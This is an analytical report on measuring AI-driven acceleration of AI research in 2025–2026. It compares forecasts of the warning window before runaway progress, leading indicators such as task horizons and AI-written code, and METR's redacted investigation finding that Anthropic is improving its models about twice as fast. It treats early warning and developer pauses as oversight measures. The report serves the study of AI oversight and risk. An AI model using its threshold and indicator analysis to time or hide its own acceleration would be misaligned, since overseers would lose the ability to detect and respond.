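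The February date deserves particular caution because the group got it by keeping only runs that matched an outcome its model had treated as very unlikely. This is the right way to update if the model was sound and the outcome was just improbable. But if the model was wrong about how automation affects progress, the remaining runs may match November's pace for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error but could not reach a firm conclusion. When they kept only runs that matched an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November, the date moved later, because runs that fit only the November figure typically had the pace rising faster.

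Others have read the same evidence more cautiously. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI to argue that it handles much shorter pieces of real research than the test scores behind many of these forecasts suggest. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This is a serious problem for the December model's method, but less of one for METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic, for which Naam had little comparable data.

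In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. AI seems to add much more research labour for each point on the capability index than he had thought. Progress also sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without more chips. But a doubling of one company's pace is too small to test the more moderate view that limited chips will stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks it "could still go either way". On that reading, the expected date of full automation is earlier, but the time from then to runaway progress is about as uncertain as before.

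### The estimates side by side

| Simulation or forecast | Start point | End point | Median interval | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Full automation of AI R&D | Three more years of progress at the old rate | about 7 months | 41% of runs manage it in some 4-month stretch, 57% in some 12-month stretch |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Full automation of AI R&D | Ten more years of progress at the old rate | over a year, if ever | 12% in some 4-month stretch, 18% in some 12-month stretch |
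| AI Futures model, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | over 3 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years |
| Lifland's own judgement, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | between 1 and 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | under 14 months | about 3 to 20 months, depending on the method |
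| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | about 14 months | 35–65% within 14 months, depending on the forecaster |

The seven months in the first row come from the calculation with median parameters, and the 14 months run from the November update to the end of 2027.

No row covers the whole warning window. The November update comes closest to estimating its early part. That part lasts 14 to 19 months if the AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May 2026 counts as the first detectable sign and a superhuman AI researcher arrives between July and December 2027. Adding Davidson and Houlden's seven months would count some months twice, because their thirty fast copies of each researcher are less capable than a superhuman AI researcher and probably closer to an automated coder.

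*AI 2027* offers a rough way to compare the simulations. Davidson and Houlden estimate that about 20% of their runs are faster than its median scenario. In the AI Futures model, 38% of runs go from superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as the *AI 2027* model's median. Some of that difference comes from the growing stock of chips in the AI Futures model, and some from its focus on taste. The two models are not independent measurements, because Davidson and Houlden used interviews and speed-up estimates from the *AI 2027* research, and the methods in the November update include a toy model by Davidson.

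The forecasts have moved further than some of the intervals in the table. According to Mowshowitz, Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. A government that had relied on the August forecast would have planned for a window years longer than the November forecast implied. Updating quickly on new evidence is reasonable, but this shift suggests that the August probabilities gave too little weight to the possibility that the model was wrong.

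A simulation also can't show which kind of curve progress follows, because the modeler chooses the equation beforehand. If the AI-driven paces of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November 2026 are exact, the standard growth equation puts the pace at 10 about 12 months after November, although that equation strictly applies only after full automation. If the pace instead doubles at regular intervals, it reaches 10 in about two and a half years, and if it rises by the same amount each month, it takes more than eight years. Small errors in the paces also change the answer, since a May figure of 1.3 would move the standard equation's estimate from 12 months to 16.

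All these intervals assume that people do little to slow development. Davidson and Houlden leave out any pauses to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks, and the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Pausing for a month to examine each of three new models would extend Davidson and Houlden's seven months to ten. Developers can therefore lengthen these intervals by pausing, but only if they start before most of the time has passed.

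## Which signs of acceleration appeared first in 2025 and 2026

To pause in time, a developer needs an indicator that changes before progress speeds up. The years 2025 and 2026 are the first in which anyone can check which indicators did. METR later found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, so an indicator gave early warning of that change only if it moved before October 2025. The table lists the main series, roughly in the order of their first readings.

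| Series | Definition | Measured by | Dated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Length of task, in skilled people's working time, that a model completes half the time | METR | 1 hour (model of February 2025), 3.6 hours (August 2025), 5.3 hours (November 2025), about 12 hours (February 2026), at least 16 hours (tested in March 2026) |
| Code written by AI | Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Anthropic | low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
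| Time saved in a trial | Change in the time programmers need for a task when they may use AI | METR | 19% longer (February to June 2025), 4% or 18% shorter (from August 2025, unreliable) |
| Value of technical work | How many times as valuable people think AI makes their work | METR | 1.3 (March 2025, from memory), 2 (March 2026) |
| Code per person | Merged code per contributor per day, relative to 2021–2024 | Anthropic | 2.5 times (last quarter of 2025), 5.8 times (first quarter of 2026), 8 times (second quarter) |
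| Staff uplift | How many times as productive staff think AI makes them | Anthropic | 2 (February 2026), 4 (March 2026), about 6 (mid-2026), about 12 (October 2026) |
| Research led by AI | Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Anthropic | under 1% (February 2026), 26% (August 2026) |
| Automated "research intern" | A system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction | OpenAI | reached in September 2026, by OpenAI's own measurements |

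Anthropic published the share of code in *When AI builds itself* and the share of research in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI announced its research intern in *Research acceleration* (2026). The horizons for 2025 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%.

### Task horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, having the model attempt the same tasks, and estimating the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The horizon more than tripled between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in August. In METR's January 2026 figures, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019.

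The earliest sign was faster growth in AI capabilities, which began in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to the past values of each of four capability measures and compares how well the curves predict values they were not fitted to. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The faster growth probably wasn't a sign of AI speeding up its own development, because AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code in 2024. Anyone who had taken it for the start of self-accelerating research would have been about a year and a half early.

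The choice of success rate also matters. METR first put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, a record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. So in late 2025, companies that needed reliable work had seen almost none of the big advance available to those that could discard half of the model's attempts.

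METR then ran out of long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, calls even the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do most of them. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, the next big advance, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and in May it called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The scores on long tasks were also too high. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks of more than eight hours.

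The horizon therefore stopped giving usable readings in spring 2026, about half a year after the pace changed at Anthropic, so it couldn't show whether the acceleration was continuing. It had also risen too early to mark when the acceleration started.

### How much of the work AI does

Claude's share of Anthropic's code probably also rose before October 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, writes that AI already produced most of the company's code in the last quarter of that year. If the rise began in February 2025, it started eight months before the measured change in pace.

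The share of code written by AI is hard to convert into a productivity gain, though. Suppose AI-written code takes people no time. When AI goes from writing none of the code to writing 80%, the same staff can produce five times as much. When it goes from 80% to 96%, they can produce five times as much again. The share rises by 80 points in the first case and only 16 in the second, so the same gain changes it less as coding gets closer to full automation. And if people spend as long checking the AI's code as they would have spent writing it, the share can reach 80% without any gain.

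The share of research that Claude leads is more relevant to a feedback loop, because it covers whole pieces of work. It was still under 1% in February 2026, four months after the pace had changed, so it gave no warning of that change. It may give warning of full automation, since it was at 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led, and a newer model might judge more generously than an older one.

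OpenAI's research intern is even harder to use as an indicator because it is a single milestone that the company itself defined and declared, with no earlier values for comparison.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that no single metric is enough to track automation. Existing benchmarks mainly test software engineering and give little evidence about who comes up with research ideas and decides which to pursue. The paper proposes that companies also track how their researchers divide their time and how the company splits its computing power between uses. A company might find, for instance, that AI writes nearly all its code but that its researchers now spend their days checking it.

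### Trials and surveys

METR ran the best-known experiment on uplift between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown reflects the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own uplift.

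METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that programmers from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits in 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Some people reported the 18% figure as a gain in productivity, but Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects that METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result.

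The experiment broke down because programmers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if they might have to work without it, and others withheld the tasks they expected it to help with most. This removed many of the largest gains from the data, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the estimate. Many programmers also ran AI agents on several tasks at once, which made the time for each task hard to interpret. The refusals were also a sign that something had changed since early 2025, though nobody can quantify it.

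METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about the speed and the value of their work with AI. The two can differ because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken two days, but that wasn't worth two days of work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, while the median estimates for value were 1.4 to 2 times as high as without AI, depending on how METR phrased the question.

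Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 trial well, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

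The survey is also weak evidence of when the gains began, because respondents estimated past uplift from memory. They recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, when the trial was finding that AI slowed programmers down. Both results could be right, since the two studies covered different people doing different work.

The average answer in Anthropic's surveys of its own staff rose much faster, from 2 in February 2026 to about 12 in October. But the survey methods changed. The early surveys had fewer than 20 participants, while the one for Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130 people, and the average changed from a median to a geometric mean. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already asked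 Anthropic for larger samples, finer answer options and more leading indicators.

Overconfidence alone can't easily explain a sixfold rise in eight months, unless people became more overconfident with each model. The polls are therefore better evidence that uplift grew than of its size at any one time.

### From uplift to pace

In July 2026, Kwa calculated what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person implied, using two steps that each made the gain smaller.

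The first step is to convert the increase in code into an increase in research productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that half, a standard economic formula gives the productivity gain as the square root of the increase in code. An eightfold increase in code therefore makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

The second step converts researchers' productivity gain into a change in the pace of progress. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which labour counts for 55% and computing power for 45%. If computing power grows no faster than before, a 2.8-fold gain in labour multiplies the pace by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. To double the pace, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

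The same two steps give these results for the earlier quarters, which Kwa did not calculate:

| Quarter | Code per person | Researcher uplift | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Kwa shows that the choice of a square root hardly affects the estimated uplift for an eightfold increase in code. This matters because nobody knows how well extra code can make up for a lack of thinking, writing and discussion. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would move their time away from coding, so AI would have to make coding about 23 times as fast per hour for the company to end up with eight times the code. They would spend the saved time on other work, and their uplift would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their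 time on it, AI would only need to make coding about four times as fast per hour, and their uplift would be about 3.1. The result is less robust for smaller increases, such as the 2.5-fold increase of late 2025.

A more serious problem is that eight times as many lines may not mean eight times as much useful code. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4. Kwa also adjusts for AI helping less with important code than with other code. Together, the two corrections reduce estimated researcher uplift to around 2, which corresponds to a pace of 1.4 to 1.5.

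People also use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that draws a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other. His calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, but they may write more code because it has become more fun.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, and he warns that others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa drew too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long-winded and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than to 8. Kwa's two steps would then make researchers 1.6 times as productive and raise the pace by only about 30%. An observer in July who accepted the eightfold figure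 could therefore believe in anything from a modest speedup to a near-doubling.

How much an uplift in labour speeds up AI progress is just as uncertain. Under Greenblatt's rule, the pace doubles at an uplift of 3.5, while Cotra's later estimate is about 10. In April 2026, when Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of 4, the company wrote that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40. The staff's survey result would therefore mean that the pace had already more than doubled under Greenblatt's rule, but that it was still far from doubling under Anthropic's estimate.

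Later evidence doesn't settle the argument between Kwa and Rush. Lifland and colleagues derive an AI-driven pace of 1.7 for November 2026, which is close to Kwa's 1.8. But they put it at only 1.2 in May, when Anthropic's code output had already reached eight times its old level. One possible reason is that research done in spring affects benchmark scores only after it has gone into a new model, some months later. If so, code output is a leading indicator with a lead of roughly one generation time. The other possibility is that Rush was right about the spring and AI became much more useful over the summer.

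### Before and after October 2025

The two indicators that had moved by October 2025 were task horizons and, most likely, the share of code written by Claude. Task horizons had started growing faster when reasoning models arrived, but the share of code did not measure whether anyone was working faster. Until June, METR's trial suggested that AI was slowing work down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2026 interview that coding models might be speeding up work by 15–20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, a level he said "doesn't register".

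The other series rose, or had their first reading, only in the last quarter of 2025 or later. For code per person and staff uplift, this may just mean that nobody had published earlier values. For research led by AI, the February value of under 1% shows that the rise did come later. This order fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, which was that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working on its own. Someone who waited to raise the alarm until AI could run whole projects would have missed the first doubling of the pace.

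Signs from outside the AI developers appeared no earlier. Todd's spring 2026 review of the evidence, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, included revenue and the price of computing. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But combined growth could speed up without any company growing faster than before, because OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total.

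The price of renting chips used to fall by about 30% a year, but then rose by 30% in four months. Todd would expect a rise if AI workers were becoming more valuable, since companies would pay more for the chips that run them. A surge of customers for coding tools would also raise the price, even if AI research had not sped up.

Todd concluded that it was too early to tell whether progress had accelerated. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, but he thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large training run. Following Greenblatt, he estimated that researchers had really become 1.6 times as productive, and he thought this made progress about 1.2 times as fast. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the trend through 2025, guessed that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing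 so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, METR's Joel Becker thought AI was probably speeding up AI work meaningfully but could not yet improve itself. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

So even six months after October 2025, when most of the series in the table were rising, careful observers didn't think the pace had nearly doubled. They had reasonable explanations for each sign on its own. They lacked a reliable way to estimate the pace from the signs, and they didn't have the scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

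### Why this doesn't establish a lead time

The share of AI-written code leads the pace of progress by eight months if the acceleration is dated from October 2025. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. If AI's own contribution became noticeable only in May 2026, when Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.2, the lead grows to 15 months. Research led by AI would then be an early sign rather than a late one, because it began to rise about three months before May.

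Nobody can count false alarms either, because Anthropic is the only company that has published a measurement of its change in pace over this period. AI also writes much of the code at other companies, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a figure of 50% of new code at Google. If progress at Google sped up some months after that share began to rise, that would support the indicator, and if it didn't, the rise at Anthropic might have been a coincidence. Outsiders can't check which happened without an equivalent of the AECI for Google's unreleased models.

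People also chose these series with hindsight. A company publishes a chart of AI-written code when it shows a notable change, and researchers then examine it because it rose. Hundreds of other internal measures may have stayed flat, or risen in 2024 and fallen back. To test a lead time fairly, someone would have to name the indicator and the threshold before the next acceleration. METR's plan to survey the same people again is a step towards this, because METR can compare their forecast of a 2.5-fold gain in March 2027 with what they report then.

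Even a lead time that held at several companies might not hold later. The eight-month lead comes from a period when progress ran at its old pace. If the lead reflects a fixed amount of progress between AI taking over the coding and research speeding up, it shrinks as progress speeds up. Eight months of progress at the old pace would take four months at twice that pace and less than four weeks at ten times that pace. An indicator that gave eight months' notice of the first doubling could give only a few weeks' notice of a later one.

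## METR's 2026 investigation of acceleration inside Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, METR gained access to the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders did not have in the spring. Its staff studied internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase was due to AI. The assessment is the most direct public evidence on whether a self-accelerating loop has begun, but readers can check only a small part of it.

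### What METR could examine

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, measures of how efficient its training had become, and the amount of computing power each kind of training used. METR also saw headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and records crediting particular advances to particular people. It held about 15 interviews on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive subjects. Its team met frequently with the two researchers METR considered best informed about acceleration at the company.

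METR did not try the unreleased models itself. It never asked for access to them and worked from records and interviews, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic also held back some information, and halfway through the investigation it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The omission matters because moving chips from safety to capabilities could itself have sped up progress.

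METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where they depended on evidence it couldn't publish.

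### From benchmark scores to a pace

An index such as the AECI puts models and test tasks on a single scale, so analysts can compare models that were given different tests. METR plotted each model's score by date and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees gained access. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

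After October 2025, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026), so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumed distribution of test-task difficulty. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

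An example with invented scores shows why this assumption matters. Suppose three models, released at equal intervals, solve 50%, 80% and 99% of the tasks in a test. If the difficulty of the tasks is spread evenly, the second improvement is smaller than the first (19 points against 30), and progress is slowing down. If difficulty follows a bell curve, the last few tasks are much harder than the rest, so going from 80% to 99% takes a rise in ability about 1.8 times as large as going from 50% to 80%, and progress is speeding up. The assumption matters most when scores are close to 100%, and METR notes that the best models already come close to that on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

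The result also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are the misleading ones.

Scores may instead have jumped once and then risen at their old rate. The Mythos models are larger than the Opus models before them, and a larger model can raise scores once without speeding up later improvements. The unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, but dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the graph quite well. If that is right, AI progress at Anthropic has still accelerated, but part of the 1.9 figure reflects a one-off gain.

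Anthropic had already published lower estimates. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model about six weeks before METR's report, put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The 1.5 figure was only a minimum, and all the figures cover largely the same period with different sets of models, so they don't show that the pace rose from 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks.

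METR's overall estimate for October 2026 is a pace of about 2, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on the AECI and other evidence, including some that Anthropic redacted. Most of those who worked on the project agreed with it, but not everyone on the team did. METR limited the estimate to well-specified tasks because it was even less sure how much faster models were improving at work without a clear goal.

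### How METR judged AI's share

At the start, METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising. Much of AI progress comes from growth in computing power, and extra research effort brings diminishing returns, so a large acceleration would have required some other input to grow remarkably fast.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute kept contributing to progress but grew no faster than its earlier trend. The remaining possible causes are AI help and other factors, such as a larger or better research staff. The interviews supported both. Brinsa cites one researcher who said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI help. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

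METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. It judged this by elimination, since nobody ran the company's research with and without AI to compare the results. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. METR is much less inclined to credit AI with the first months of the acceleration, when it thinks other causes played a large role.

Uncertainty about AI's share adds to uncertainty about the pace. A pace of 2 is an increase of 1 over the old rate, so if AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8. The same calculation for other values gives a wide range:

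| Overall pace | Pace due to AI if it caused half the increase | Pace due to AI if it caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

At the low end of the range, AI would have changed the pace of development by less than it normally varies from year to year, and at the high end, AI would have more than doubled it. The figure of 1.7 that forecasters at the AI Futures Project used to move their dates earlier is towards the middle of the range.

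Almost all of this effect comes from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so human labour still limited the loop in October 2026. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make such contributions. If AI starts to do whole parts of the work alone, the past year's acceleration may be a poor guide to what follows.

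### Possible limits over the next year

METR considered whether a shortage of new algorithmic ideas, computing power for training, computing power for experiments, or data could stop progress. It saw no evidence that any of these would stop it in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

The finding is also weaker than it may sound. A shortage of chips for experiments could let Anthropic improve its models at twice the old rate for years but prevent it from ever reaching four times the old rate. Because METR saw no bottlenecks, it concludes that there is a significant risk of further acceleration, but it does not predict that further acceleration will happen.

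METR saw the kind of internal data that could help settle how far AI labour can replace experiments. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public learned METR's conclusion without the numbers that others could have used to improve their models.

### Reasons the estimate could be too high or too low

Anthropic's index, the AECI, measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Todd could not get a clear account of how it differs from Epoch's index, but his best guess is that it contains more coding and more multi-step tasks, while the top of Epoch's index depends more on mathematics. He thinks coding and multi-step work matter more for starting a feedback loop, so he would watch the AECI most closely.

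They are also skills that companies can train directly, because a computer can mark the results. So a model's score may rise much faster than its ability to decide which experiment is worth running. Naam objects more broadly that automatically marked tests favour tidy tasks over the messy ones that make up most real work. He gives a reason to doubt the 1.9 figure but doesn't offer an alternative.

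Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. If a normal year would have brought 20 points on the index instead of 15, the recent 29 points would be only about 1.45 times the normal pace. METR can't repeat the earlier period to find out which rate was normal. It mentions both this possibility and the risk that it has underestimated the effect of hiring and other causes unrelated to AI.

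Other considerations support a higher figure. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again, and further automation could raise them more. Growth on the AECI has also sometimes understated growth in models' real-world achievements, so the emphasis on checkable tasks doesn't always exaggerate progress.

The evidence of recent increases deserves particular weight because the index value of 1.9 is an average over a whole year. If the pace of development was 1 in October 2025 and rose by the same amount every month, it would have had to reach 2.8, nearly three times its starting level, by October 2026 to average 1.9.

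### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's early warning threshold is the point at which AI doubles the speed of the company's research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

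METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". In its review of the risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might well have crossed the threshold. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey in it provided little evidence.

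Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing in November that Anthropic appeared to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of METR's report and the company's policy.

Some of this disagreement depends on what counts towards the doubling. If only AI's contribution counts, and hiring is left out, METR's central figures for October give 1.8. This is slightly below the threshold, even though the overall pace is 2. But METR's range is much wider than this shortfall, so its figures can't show whether AI's contribution alone reached the threshold.

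Small differences in the estimate can also shift the estimated date of crossing a threshold by months. The AI Futures Project puts the AI-driven pace at 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. At that rate, two people whose estimates differ by half a point would date the same threshold crossing six months apart. A threshold of exactly 2 can trigger a timely response only if the company decides in advance how to act on an estimated range such as 1.5 to 2.8. Otherwise it can always wait for a better measurement.

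A single internal test would not have settled the matter either. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares models' scores on a test of how well they could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. But Mythos 5, which came out after Mythos Preview, scored only 50.3%, so the scores don't rise steadily from one model to the next. Mowshowitz suggests several reasons Anthropic might not have released Model 2, such as that it is specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors speed up. Whatever the reason, outsiders who tested only public models would have missed the highest of these scores.

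### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its policy on increasingly capable models, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, though he found it hard to say by how much. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details are commercially valuable and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about.

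This is a reasonable argument for keeping methods secret, but it is less convincing for rates, because competitors could learn little about Anthropic's methods from how much faster one stage of training has become. Anthropic could answer that competitors would still learn where to look. That objection doesn't apply to a confidential briefing, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He also praises the company for allowing the investigation.

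Mowshowitz thinks METR implies that the evidence it had to leave out makes a stronger case than the evidence it could publish. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's knew how to combine it into one picture. A government official who read all 100 pages would probably understand the causes better but would still face a wide range of possible rates of progress.

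NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Evidence of fast progress might please investors but alarm regulators, so it's hard to tell whether the company had a commercial interest in showing faster or slower progress. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its own policy and what it will do to strengthen safety and security.

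### What a doubled pace reveals about the time left

METR's finding is a plausible first sign of self-accelerating research, but it barely narrows down how long the warning window could be. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old rate. The following table shows five ways this could have happened. Its figures are calculated from that total and do not come from METR.

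| What happened after October 2025 | Pace in October 2026 | Time from then to pace 10 if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| One jump in ability, then progress at the old rate | 1 | never |
| The pace rose to 1.9 at once and stayed there | 1.9 | never |
| The pace rose by the same amount each month | 2.8 | 4 years |
| The pace rose by the same percentage each month | 3.2 | about 1 year |
| The pace followed the standard growth equation | 4.3 | about 2 months |

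METR's evidence counts against the two extreme cases. The scores of the newest unreleased models make a single jump unlikely, and a current pace of 4.3 is well above the range that METR considers plausible. The other three cases remain possible, and in one of them progress never runs away. None of these three accounts for the part of the acceleration that AI didn't cause.

It is also unclear when the window opened. By the time METR published its findings, 13 months had passed if AI was already speeding up research noticeably in October 2025, or six months if its contribution became noticeable only in May 2026. Calculating what share of the window had passed would also require knowing when, or whether, it ends.

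More scores from inside Anthropic could narrow the range fairly quickly. From October 2026 to January 2027, its models would gain about 7 points on the AECI if the pace had settled at 1.9, about 12 if it kept rising by the same amount each month, and about 14 if it kept rising by the same percentage. Those scores would probably let an observer tell a steady pace from a rising one within a few months, unless another unusually large model caused a jump. It would take longer to tell whether the pace was rising by a constant amount, which leaves about four years, or by a constant percentage, which leaves about one.

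Public models are a poorer substitute. METR returned to them two weeks after its report on Anthropic, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Outsiders who want to know which row of the table applies will therefore depend, at least for now, on scores that Anthropic decides to share.

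## How late the measurements arrive

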